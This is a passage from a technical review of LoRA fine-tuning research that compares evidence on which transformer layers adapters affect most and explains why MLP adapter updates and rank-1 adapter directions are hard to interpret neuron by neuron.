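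In a better test, described in an appendix, Zuo and colleagues recorded a block's output with the adapters switched off, then ran the adapted model with the recorded output in place of the block's own. If the adapters make no difference to a block's output, the swap changes nothing and the block scores zero. Layer 0's general importance would therefore no longer raise its score in the example above.

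| Dataset | MLP share, rank-8 adapters (%) | MLP share, rank-16 adapters (%) | MLP share, no adapters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-EN | 62.4 | 62.5 | 58.1 |
| Code-Alpaca | 63.8 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| Dolly | 62.5 | 62.2 | 56.2 |

MLP layers still have the larger share under the better test, so the finding that they carry more of the adaptation than attention still holds. But the original figure of 58.4% is within the range for a model with no adapters, so it is very weak evidence about LoRA. The adapters seem to add 3 to 6 percentage points. Even that is uncertain, because the figures in the last column must come from a different intervention. In a model without adapters, the swap would replace each output with itself.

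The appendix reports the swap only for MLP layers and attention blocks as a whole, not for individual layers, so it does not answer the objection to the layer ranking. That objection is strongest for layers 0 to 2, since every later layer depends on their output.

Zuo and colleagues also used the base-model scores to choose where to put adapters, which doesn't require the scores to isolate the effect of fine-tuning. They trained rank-16 adapters in 8 of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Average accuracy on eight commonsense tests was 59.1%, compared with 56.9% for adapters in every layer, though both figures come from single runs. In the larger Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the advantage averaged only about 0.2 points over three runs per model.

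With 12 layers adapted in a 36-layer model trained on Alpaca-ZH, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.3 for the layers the method chose, 14.1 for the first twelve, 15.0 for the last twelve and 16.4 for a random twelve. With only 4 or 8 layers adapted, taking the first ones worked almost as well as choosing them by score. Adapting fewer layers had an advantage on the commonsense tests, but here adapting all 36 gave a far lower perplexity of 5.75.

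A more direct approach is to remove parts of the adapter and leave the base model intact, as Ward and colleagues did with their rank-1 reasoning adapter. In *RSRA*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and removed the adapter from one matrix at a time to measure how far that layer's activations moved. Removing the 25% of adapters with the largest effect on activations raised the loss by just over 0.20, compared with 0.07 for a random 25% and 0.03 for the 25% with the smallest effect. The most influential adapters were concentrated at particular combinations of layer and matrix, and adapters in the same layer could differ greatly in effect, which a ranking of whole layers would hide.

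### Where do the activations change most?

In most comparisons of activations before and after fine-tuning, the later layers change most. For *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) fine-tuned 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, some with LoRA and some without. Billa measured the change at each depth by rotating the new activations to match the old ones as closely as possible and taking the remaining distance. The change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs.

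Some increase with depth is expected, since the residual stream carries every earlier change into later layers. Another possible cause is that later layers receive larger weight updates. Billa tested this by rescaling the updates after each training step so that every layer moved by the same fraction of its weight norm. The increase remained in 10 of 12 cases in small models with the usual design, where the MLP layer reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. It clearly remained in only 2 of 8 cases in small models where attention and the MLP read the same input in parallel. Larger updates near the output therefore explain the pattern in some models but not in others. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, the two designs differed less, and the increase remained in both when the training task was ordinary next-token prediction.

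Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Scenes*, also found late changes when they adapted Whisper, a speech recognition model, to classify emotions. They put adapters on the attention matrices throughout the encoder, which processes the sound. The adapters hardly changed the size of each block's output relative to the residual stream in the early layers, but increased it near the top, more for attention than for the MLP layers. The researchers also applied the trained emotion classifier to the residual stream at every layer, a version of the logit lens. Its predictions stayed far from the final ones until about layer 27 of 32, then converged quickly.

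Ma and colleagues call this delayed specialisation. They may be right, but the classifier was trained on the top layer, so it could easily miss information about emotions that lower layers represent in another form. They also did not test whether the upper adapters could do the task with the lower ones removed.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (Mishra, 2025) reports the greatest change in the middle layers. Mishra fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 12 layers in its smallest version, for summarisation on news articles and measured how far the attention weights moved from those of the base model. The paper is inconsistent about which layers changed most, naming layers 2, 3 and 5 in one place and layers 5 to 8 in another. One chart shows a change of 0.85 for a single attention head, while another gives 0.024 as the highest value for any layer. With 12 heads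 per layer, one head at 0.85 would raise its layer's average to at least 0.07, so the charts can't both be straightforward summaries of the same data.

Mishra then trained adapters on Q and V in layers 2, 3 and 5 only. The summaries scored 0.182 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words instead of word pairs, compared with 0.148 for ordinary LoRA and 0.186 for full fine-tuning. But the three-layer run also used a higher learning rate and smaller batches. The ordinary LoRA run probably had poor settings, because it scored lower on ROUGE-2 than the model before fine-tuning (0.050 against 0.057). Without a run on three other layers, we can't tell whether the choice of layers mattered.

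### Where does an adapter help most?

Several placement experiments favour the middle of the model for mathematics and reasoning. Zhao and colleagues got their best result on OLMo2-7B with adapters in only part of the model, and they found the same tendency at two larger sizes. On GSM8K, OLMo2-13B scored 30% with adapters in the middle three fifths of its layers and 27% with adapters in every layer. OLMo2-32B scored 32% with adapters in the second and third fifths from the bottom and 29% with adapters in every layer. A 3-point lead is about 40 problems, and the best arrangement was different at each size, so some of the lead may be luck. "Middle" is also a loose term here, since the best segment in the 7B model ran from one fifth to two fifths of the way up.

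*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B for safety with rank-1 adapters on the up projections of 16 of its 48 layers. Adapting layers 17 to 32 gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning than adapting layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40, and matched adapting all layers on two reasoning benchmarks. However, the ranges overlap, and none includes the last few layers.

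*Beyond Temperature* (2026) reports that adapting only the last layers was enough for a different goal, making generated text less repetitive. In TinyLlama-1.1B, adapters in layers 18 to 22 did about as well as adapters in all 22 layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adapters in the last five layers won 57.3% of comparisons with adapters in every layer.

These studies differ in both model and task, so on their own they can't show which of the two moves the best location. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, varied the task while keeping the model the same. They gave Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of things to learn:

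- a made-up word for a familiar concept, such as "daxel" for bird
- an invented fact, such as the capital of an imaginary country
- a rule of behaviour, such as asking for the recipient when a request for an email doesn't name one
- a causal rule, such as that opening a certain valve lowers the temperature
- a procedure that counts as finished only when every step is complete

For each task, they trained adapters in an early, middle or late group of eight layers, or in all 32 layers. They tested whether the model had learned the material, whether it could use the material in new contexts, and whether it avoided using it where it did not apply. The table lists the accuracy on each test in that order, as a percentage averaged over three seeds.

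| Task | Early | Middle | Late | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word | 97.2 / 40.6 / 68.0 | 86.4 / 50.7 / 44.2 | 76.3 / 55.0 / 33.7 | 99.7 / 84.9 / 39.7 |
| New fact | 32.4 / 20.4 / 37.6 | 38.0 / 35.3 / 46.9 | 52.1 / 63.1 / 57.1 | 89.6 / 82.0 / 33.3 |
| Behaviour | 84.1 / 88.2 / 73.1 | 88.0 / 90.4 / 85.8 | 93.1 / 87.6 / 64.2 | 94.0 / 94.2 / 89.6 |
| Causal rule | 93.5 / 55.1 / 28.4 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 50.0 | 96.3 / 58.7 / 44.7 | 100.0 / 80.2 / 50.0 |
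| Procedure | 74.9 / 33.8 / 44.0 | 75.6 / 62.4 / 76.4 | 60.0 / 58.7 / 82.0 | 82.7 / 68.7 / 75.1 |

Adapters in early layers were best for learning a new word, those in late layers for learning a new fact, and those in middle layers for using a causal rule or a procedure in new contexts. The best layers can differ even within one task. Early adapters learned the new words best but were the worst at using them in new contexts. When the task was to learn a behaviour, late adapters were better at learning what to do, and middle adapters were better at learning when not to do it.

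Adapters in all layers had four times as many parameters, which probably explains part of their advantage. When Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment with ranks adjusted to equalize the parameter counts, the main differences between early, middle and late layers remained. The artificial tasks and the amount of training data are harder to correct for. The researchers chose that amount using adapters in all layers, which may have left the smaller sets of adapters with too little data.

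They then tried the same tasks on four more models. Late adapters beat early ones at using new facts in all five models, and middle adapters beat early ones at using procedures in all five. The advantage of early adapters for learning new words appeared in four of the five. The task explained 25.0% of the variation in the results and the model explained 34.2%, so a range of layers that works well in one model may not work well in another.

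Depth matters partly because an adapter can only make use of the layers that run after it. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early* (2026) compares an adapter in layer 6 with one in layer 20, after the middle layers, in Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes the text through the same stack of layers several times. When each adapter was active only in the last of four passes, the layer-6 adapter scored 21.6 and the layer-20 adapter 2.6, barely above the frozen model's 2.5. When the adapters were active in every pass, both scored at least 24. The middle layers could then work on the layer-20 adapter's output in the following pass. So a late adapter may fail even though it learns something useful, because the layers that would use it have already run.

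### Does the disagreement come from the measure or the task?

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, because Zuo and colleagues got two different answers from one model. When they ablated blocks in Qwen2.5-0.5B, layers 0 to 2 mattered most on every dataset. In a later experiment on the same model, they adapted eight layers chosen only from the upper half, so layers 0 to 2 had no adapters. Perplexity was only 0.6% higher on Code-Alpaca and 1.8% higher on Alpaca-EN than with an unrestricted choice of eight. The model therefore needs its first layers to work, but it can learn these tasks well without adapters on them.

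The choice of measure may also explain why activation comparisons find the largest changes in late layers, while placement tests on reasoning find that adapters help most in middle layers. An adapter in a middle layer can cause a difference in activations that keeps growing up to the final layer, in which case both results would be correct.

Differences in task are the more likely reason that placement tests disagree. Within Llama-3.1-8B, the best group of layers changed with the task even though adapter size and test method stayed the same. So it makes sense that late adapters can be enough to reduce repetition, while mathematics benefits from adapters in the middle layers. AdaLoRA's emphasis on the top layers is harder to explain, because DeBERTa differs from the newer models in both its design and the task it had to learn. Mishra's result is too inconsistent to help settle the question.

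| Study | What it measured | Adapters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdaLoRA* | Rank kept during training; accuracy by placement | All layers, attention and MLP; selected layers | Late |
| *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* | Directions needed for 90% of the weight change | None, full fine-tuning | Highest in the middle |
| Zuo and colleagues | Change in token probability after ablating a block | Q, K and V, all layers | Layers 0 to 2, then varies with the dataset |
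| Liu and colleagues | Loss after removing parts of the adapter | All layers | Particular matrices in particular layers |
| Billa | Change in activations | Full fine-tuning and LoRA in all layers | Late |
| Ma and colleagues | Size of block outputs; logit lens | Attention, all encoder layers | Late |
| Mishra | Change in attention weights | None for the measurement; then Q and V in layers 2, 3 and 5 | Middle, with inconsistent layer numbers |
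| Zhao and colleagues | Mathematics accuracy by placement | Selected fifths of the layers | Middle |
| *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* | Safety and reasoning by placement | Up projections, 16 of 48 layers | Middle |
| *Beyond Temperature* | Text quality by placement | Last five layers or all layers | Late is enough |
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Learning, use in new contexts and restraint by placement | Eight layers or all layers | Depends on the task and the model |

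## Why is an MLP update hard to read neuron by neuron?

The MLP matrices are often a good place for an adapter, but it is hard to work out what an adapter there has learned. One obstacle is the number of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that Ward and colleagues adapted for reasoning, has 27,648 in each of its 64 layers, or 1,769,472 in all. Even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, contains one number for each neuron in its layer, whichever of the three MLP matrices it is applied to, so it can involve every neuron in that layer.

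The model has too many neurons to read by hand. To compare their adapters with ordinary neurons, Ward and colleagues had a language model describe the first 60 neurons in each layer, which came to 3,840 neurons, or about 0.2% of the total. Automatic descriptions can cover a whole model, though. The main difficulty is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and an MLP adapter's effect on a neuron often depends on how the rest of the text has already affected it.

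### Several features on two neurons

The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. The features differed in importance, and the researchers varied how often each was present. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

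Overlapping directions cause errors mainly when two features occur together, so rare features can share space with few errors. High-dimensional spaces can also hold many features with little overlap. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

A small invented case shows why this makes single neurons ambiguous. Suppose two neurons store three features. French text sets the first neuron to 1, computer code sets the second to 1, and poetry sets both to 1. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations, a later layer can recover the features with

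French = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), code = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), poetry = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

| Text | h₁ | h₂ | French | Code | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Poetry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and code together | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works except when French and code appear together, which the later layer misclassifies as poetry. This does little harm if such texts are rare. But neither neuron has a single meaning, and a change to one of them affects more than one feature. If fine-tuning adds 0.5 to the first neuron's activation on every text, the French score rises from 1 to 1.5 on French text. On a poem, the poetry score also rises to 1.5, and the French score becomes 0.5. Someone who saw only that the first neuron's activation had risen could not tell which of these effects the training was meant to produce.

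Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how closely their toy networks resemble real ones. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a similar arrangement in Pythia, a family of open models. They looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. In one early layer, three neurons responded to "social security" but mostly did not respond when only one of the words appeared. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly than to "social security". The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

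*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the superposition hypothesis. It also reports that learned directions, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, are often much more monosemantic than single neurons.

However, a feature can be spread over several neurons without being in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender, sport and whether the person was alive. A model could represent a living female footballer by activating all three, and each neuron would still have one clear meaning. So when an adapter changes three neurons' activations together, they may represent one feature in superposition or a combination of three readable ones, and we can't tell which from the adapter's weights.

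A neuron is also easy to mislabel. In Pythia-70M, one neuron responded to "prime factors" and many different phrases besides, but someone who looked only at the 20 texts that activated it most would have missed most of those phrases. Another neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers very well, but when Gurnee and colleagues counted its activations over ordinary text, fewer than half came from paper titles and the rest came from section headings.

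### What a rank-1 change does in each matrix

Even if every neuron had a reliable label, the three MLP matrices would still have to be read differently. Consider a rank-1 adapter on the gate projection. Let s = α(a·x) be its strength on the current token and bᵢ the entry of b for neuron i. The adapter changes the neuron's gate input from gᵢ·x to gᵢ·x + sbᵢ, so the output of the MLP layer changes by

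Σᵢ [ SiLU(gᵢ·x + sbᵢ) − SiLU(gᵢ·x) ] (uᵢ·x) dᵢ

When s is small, this is approximately

s Σᵢ bᵢ SiLU′(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) dᵢ

where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. The slope is close to 0 when the gate input is very negative, 0.5 when it is zero, and close to 1 when it is large. The adapter fixes only bᵢ. The slope and uᵢ·x come from the frozen model's response to the text, and uᵢ·x can have either sign. So the same adapter at the same strength can raise a neuron's activation on one text, lower it on another and leave it almost alone on a third.

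The effect of an up-projection adapter at a given strength depends on the text only through the gates. It has almost no effect on a neuron whose gate is closed, because SiLU(gᵢ·x) is then nearly zero. A gate-projection adapter can open the gate if s is large enough. This may help explain why adapters on gate projections had the largest average effect on the model's predictions when Ward and colleagues switched off their adapters one at a time.

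A down adapter reads the neurons' activations and adds some multiple of the same direction b on every text.

A layer with three neurons is enough to show the difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, each neuron in this example writes to its own coordinate of a three-dimensional residual stream. Two texts put the neurons in the following states.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
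| Text A, gate input | 2 | −5 | 0 |
| Text A, up value | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Text B, gate input | −5 | 2 | 0 |
| Text B, up value | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Before fine-tuning, the activations are (1.76, −0.07, 0) on text A and (−0.03, 3.52, 0) on text B. We then add one adapter at a time. The gate and up adapters each have b = (1, 1, 1) and strength s = 1 on both texts. The down adapter has a = (1, 1, 1), b = (1, 0, 1) and α = 1.

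| Adapter on | Change on text A | Change on text B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | (1.10, −0.08, 0.73) | (−0.04, 2.19, −0.73) |
| Up | (1.76, −0.03, 0) | (−0.03, 1.76, 0) |
| Down | (1.69, 0, 1.69) | (3.49, 0, 3.49) |

For neuron 1 on text A, for example, the gate adapter raises the gate input from 2 to 3. SiLU(2) is 1.76, SiLU(3) is 2.86, and the up value is 1, so the activation rises by 1.10. On text B the gate is firmly closed, so the same increase in gate input has almost no effect on the activation. Neuron 3's activation changes by the same amount on both texts but in opposite directions, because its up value changes sign. Across all the neurons, the gate adapter's changes on the two texts are about 104 degrees apart, although its strength was the same on both. The up adapter's changes on the two texts are also nearly at right angles to each other.

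The down adapter writes along the same line on both texts, but the number that sets how much it writes is harder to interpret, because many different combinations of neuron activations would give the same total. On text A the total comes almost entirely from neuron 1, and on text B it comes almost entirely from neuron 2.

Gate and up adapters therefore have a readable input side and a scattered output side. A researcher can record a·x on many texts and look for what the highest values have in common, but the effect of b changes from text to text. Down adapters are the reverse, since b is a single direction to examine and a is a pattern over all the layer's neurons. If all the weights in a were the same size in Llama-3.1-8B, any 20 of them would account for only 0.14% of its squared length, so listing them would reveal very little.

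"Readable" here means only that there is a single direction to examine, which may still mix several features. How much the output of a gate or up adapter varies in direction also depends on when the adapter is active. If it is strongly active only on one word in one kind of sentence, the neurons may be in much the same state each time, in which case the adapter will write nearly the same direction.

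An MLP update is even harder to read when several matrices in one layer have adapters, because the adapters' effects do not simply add up. On text A, the gate adapter alone raises neuron 1's activation by 1.10 and the up adapter alone raises it by 1.76, a total of 2.86. With both, the activation becomes SiLU(3) × 2 = 5.72, a rise of 3.95. A down adapter would then act on this changed activation. Ward and colleagues adapted all three matrices in every layer, so explaining each adapter separately would leave out these interactions.

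Turning up an adapter to see what it does can also mislead. In the example, multiplying the gate adapter's strength by 50 changes its output on text A from (1.10, −0.08, 0.73) to about (50, 90, 50). Neuron 2, which the adapter hardly affected at normal strength, now changes most because the larger adapter input opens its gate. Ward and colleagues tried steering with their adapter directions and saw noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal magnitude, where the model tended to write "Wait" and reconsider its answer. They called the results inconclusive and did not identify the cause. If part of the steering worked by scaling up gate adapters, the effect may be one that those adapters don't have at normal strength.

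### Are the middle layers harder to read?

The quickest way to interpret a direction in the residual stream is to find the tokens associated with it. For a direction that the model writes, a researcher can multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens, to find the tokens whose scores it raises. If the model reads the direction, as with the vector a in a gate adapter, the researcher can compare it with the input token embeddings.

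The test can be informative. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to neurons active on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raised the scores of most capitalised words and lowered those of most lowercase ones, as expected before a new sentence. The lowercase words they raised most included "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help to produce web addresses, where a lowercase name follows a full stop.

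We should expect less from this test in the middle of the network, because the model has already transformed the input tokens and several layers still have to act on a direction before it affects the output. A direction there may not resemble any word, for example if it helps a later layer track the steps of a proof.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how often the test works for sparse autoencoder features at each depth. They counted a feature as readable if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the first layers were readable from the input tokens, but almost none were after the first third of the model. The share readable from the output tokens rose from near zero in the first layers to more than half in the last. Around layer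 11 of 32, both shares were below 1%.

Gemma 2, a family of models that use the same matrix for input and output tokens, had a U-shaped curve, with the most readable features near the first and last layers. The exact percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection, but the pattern changed little when they varied the cutoffs over a wide range. The ranking of Llama's layers kept a correlation with the original ranking of at least 0.97 for output tokens and 0.79 for input tokens.

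Liu and Deng also checked whether readable features had the predicted effect. They removed one readable feature at a time and compared the effect with that of removing an unreadable feature of similar size from the same layer. Removing the readable feature made the larger difference to its own top token in 88 to 100% of pairs.

A feature that matches no word can still affect attention in the next layer. Liu and Deng multiplied the direction each feature writes by the next layer's Q and K matrices to test whether it changed the attention heads' queries or keys. This effect was largest in the middle layers of both Gemma 2 and Llama. Removing a feature that this test identified as query-specialised changed the attention pattern by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. So if a down adapter in a middle layer writes a direction that matches no word, the next layer's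 Q and K matrices are a sensible place to look for its effect.

This evidence that the logit lens works less well in the middle layers comes from sparse autoencoder features, not neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons were harder to read in the early layers. They searched for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models by training simple classifiers that could each use only a few neurons. Many early neurons responded to long lists of unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single broad context, such as French text or Go code.

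They tested some of these neurons by setting their activation to zero. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8%, with little effect on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The neuron in the larger model may be just as easy to label, but it contributes much less to the model's predictions on French text.

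Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence in the weights. In theory, a neuron that detects many phrases in superposition needs large input weights and a large negative bias, so that it ignores weak partial matches. They multiplied the size of the input weights by the bias for every neuron, and the first quarter of the layers stood out for large negative products. Llama's neurons have no bias term, so the test doesn't apply to them in this form.

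Google DeepMind's 2023 *Fact Finding* posts, which study early layers, point to the same conclusion. The company's interpretability team tried to explain how Pythia-2.8B gets from an athlete's name to the right sport. The team isolated MLP layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons and could identify the sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. It then tested the simple explanation that each neuron detects particular pairs of first name and surname and directly adds the facts about those people.

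The tests contradicted this explanation. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another, whereas a neuron that detects Jordan should matter equally for all of them. Breaking the connections between the five layers also reduced performance, so later layers were using the results of earlier ones.

The team did find one neuron in layer 5 that was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". The team concluded that the neuron was probably not monosemantic, and that they had mostly failed to explain the lookup.

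Two years later, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still said it was unclear how trained MLP layers store facts. They constructed MLP layers that store given facts, rather than trying to decode trained ones.

There is little evidence on how readable neurons are at different depths. Google DeepMind studied only early layers, so its difficulties there don't show that the middle is any easier. Gurnee and colleagues searched for features they had chosen in advance, so a few good matches in the middle layers don't show what share of the neurons there are readable. A proper comparison would describe a random sample of neurons at every depth and score how well the descriptions predict new activations. Until someone does this on a model like Llama, it is safer to say that middle layers are harder to read in terms of words, though their neurons may be no harder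 to read than those in early layers.

### The case for reading neurons anyway

Despite superposition, a model may use few neurons for any one task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues this from experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the evidence comes from subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" higher than "is". The researchers defined m as the correct verb's score minus the incorrect verb's, and looked for the smallest set of neurons, or circuit, that would preserve m.

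To test a circuit C, they replaced the activation of every neuron outside it with its average. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the whole preference. The reverse test removed the circuit and kept everything else. Its value should be 0 if nothing outside the circuit can produce the preference.

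About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, came close to passing both tests. SAE features did about equally well, which goes against the common belief that only a learned dictionary can give circuits this small. Arora and colleagues report supporting results for two Gemma 2 models.

Two choices made the neurons look better than they had in earlier work. The first was to use the activations before the down projection, where the neurons are, instead of the output after it. Circuits built from the output coordinates were about 100 times larger. This fits the distinction Elhage and colleagues draw between neurons and the residual stream. SiLU acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage features to line up with neurons. Nothing comparable acts on single coordinates of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect any one of its 4,096 coordinates to have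 a meaning.

The second choice was a better way to find the important neurons. For each neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activation between two versions of a sentence, such as singular and plural, by an estimate of its effect on m. They calculated this estimate with the attention weights and the curved part of SiLU fixed at their values for that sentence, which makes the calculation more stable. They used this simplification only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

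They also used neurons to trace a chain of reasoning in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model must get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method found 257 neurons with a large effect. A language model had already written 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the one kept was the one that best helped a second model predict the neuron's activation. The researchers picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in the way the group's label would suggest. For instance, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

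Weakening or strengthening one neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions. The neuron's description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

These 23 neurons also give a little evidence about depth. Twelve come from layers 13 to 23, so neurons in and just above the middle of Llama can be readable. None come from layers 7 to 12, close to where Liu and Deng found that features had the least connection to words. But the 23 neurons are a hand-picked set from a single question, so the gap in layers 7 to 12 may well be due to chance.

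Some of the labels are also imprecise. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron whose description is mainly about Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". More than 90% of the 257 neurons were left out of the final selection. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections between neurons. In a separate test on subject-verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

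A small circuit can also consist of neurons with several meanings. In the invented example with French, code and poetry, a poem requires only two neurons, but both respond to something else in other texts. Superposition depends on only a few features being present at once, so it is compatible with a small circuit on any one sentence. The experiments show that a researcher can often find the neurons that matter for a particular prediction. A general explanation of an adapter would need neuron labels that hold for every text, which is a stronger requirement.

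Whether a model's MLP layers have gates may also affect how easy its neurons are to read. Gurnee and colleagues and Google DeepMind worked on Pythia, whose MLP layers have no gate. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers, which Llama has, may let a model store more features while using few neurons at a time. If so, Llama would be easier to read than the older results suggest, but none of these studies compared otherwise similar models with and without gates.

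These results suggest analyzing adapters one text at a time. On a given token, a small gate adapter changes neuron i's activation by roughly s bᵢ SiLU′(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x). A researcher could multiply this change by the neuron's estimated effect on the answer and rank all 14,336 neurons by the product. Even if every entry of b is sizeable, many neurons will have closed gates or little effect on that answer, so the list of important ones may be short. Arora and colleagues studied models without adapters, so we don't yet know how short these lists are after fine-tuning, or whether the same neurons recur across texts.

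## What do the directions of a rank-1 adapter respond to?

The input side of an adapter is easier to study than its effect on thousands of neurons. Ward and colleagues studied the input side by finding where a·x was high in their rank-1 adapter, which made Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct reason at length before answering.

Ward and colleagues trained the adapter on s1k-1.1, a set of 1,000 problems with reasoning traces and answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that works through problems in writing. The adapter was trained to predict each next token of the traces, in five passes through the data. Its trainable parameters numbered less than 0.03% of the weights in the model being fine-tuned. Ward and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME 2024 and MATH500, and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. The counts of correct answers in the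 table are calculated from the published scores and the size of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 23.3% (7) | 50.0% (15) | 60.0% (18) | 73% |
| MATH500 (500 problems) | 83.4% (417) | 91.0% (455) | 92.2% (461) | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (198 questions) | 49.0% (97) | 58.1% (115) | 59.1% (117) | 90% |

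The adapter achieved most of the gain on all three benchmarks, but the differences between percentages in the last column mean little. On AIME, one more correct answer would have raised the percentage by 9 points, and on GPQA-Diamond the adapter was only two questions behind full fine-tuning.

Three reasoning benchmarks also don't measure what else full fine-tuning changed. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, took models trained with reinforcement learning, kept only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update, and scaled it up to the size of the whole update. Earlier work had found that this preserves nearly all the gain in reasoning. But in four models trained purely with reinforcement learning, 15 of 16 scores for instruction following, general knowledge and safety fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. Ye and colleagues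 conclude that the discarded directions maintain these abilities. The scaling may also have contributed to the drop, since it makes the remaining direction much stronger than it was in the trained model. A fifth model, whose training included supervised stages, improved on three of the four tests, so it is unclear whether a supervised adapter like Ward's would have the same weakness.

### How were the directions labelled?

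Ward and colleagues had 448 components to label, one for each adapted matrix. They ran the adapted model on all of its training text and collected the 64 contexts in which each component was most active. They used the language model gpt-5-mini to describe, in at most ten words, what each component responded to in these contexts. The model then graded each component as specific and clear, as broad or noisy but still consistent with every example, or as polysemantic.

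It put 22% of the components, about 99, in the first group. Ordinary MLP neurons from the unadapted model did about equally well. Ward and colleagues consider this a good result because other researchers already make practical use of neurons. More than three quarters of the adapter's components still lack a clear label.

The components were more often active than neurons on answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organise an argument. The neurons' labels came from the same kind of text, so the difference isn't simply due to the large amount of mathematics in the training data.

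The grading was lenient in that the same language model wrote and judged each description using the same 64 examples, which were the component's strongest activations. A harder test would be whether the description predicts the component's activity on new text, including weak activity.

The labels may also describe only a component's positive values. The sign of *a* is arbitrary, so large negative values matter as much as large positive ones, but the instructions to gpt-5-mini describe activations on a scale from 0 to 10. If the examples came only from the positive end, a component could count as monosemantic even if it responded to something unrelated at the negative end.

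### What does the "Wait" direction do?

Ward and colleagues show three components in detail, which they say they cherry-picked. One is most active on the word "Wait" and on nearby commas and full stops. Another responds to single-letter variables and exponents in mathematics, and the third to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. They hid the third component's weaker activations to make it easier to display, but the adapter still writes to the model on those tokens.

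Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step. When the first component is active on "Wait", the model has already written the word, so that activity can only affect what follows, such as the start of a correction. Activity on a full stop just before "Wait" could help to produce the word. The label doesn't distinguish between these roles. A researcher could find out which one matters by switching the component off only on full stops, then only on "Wait", and comparing what the model writes.

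### Are the clearer features spread across components?

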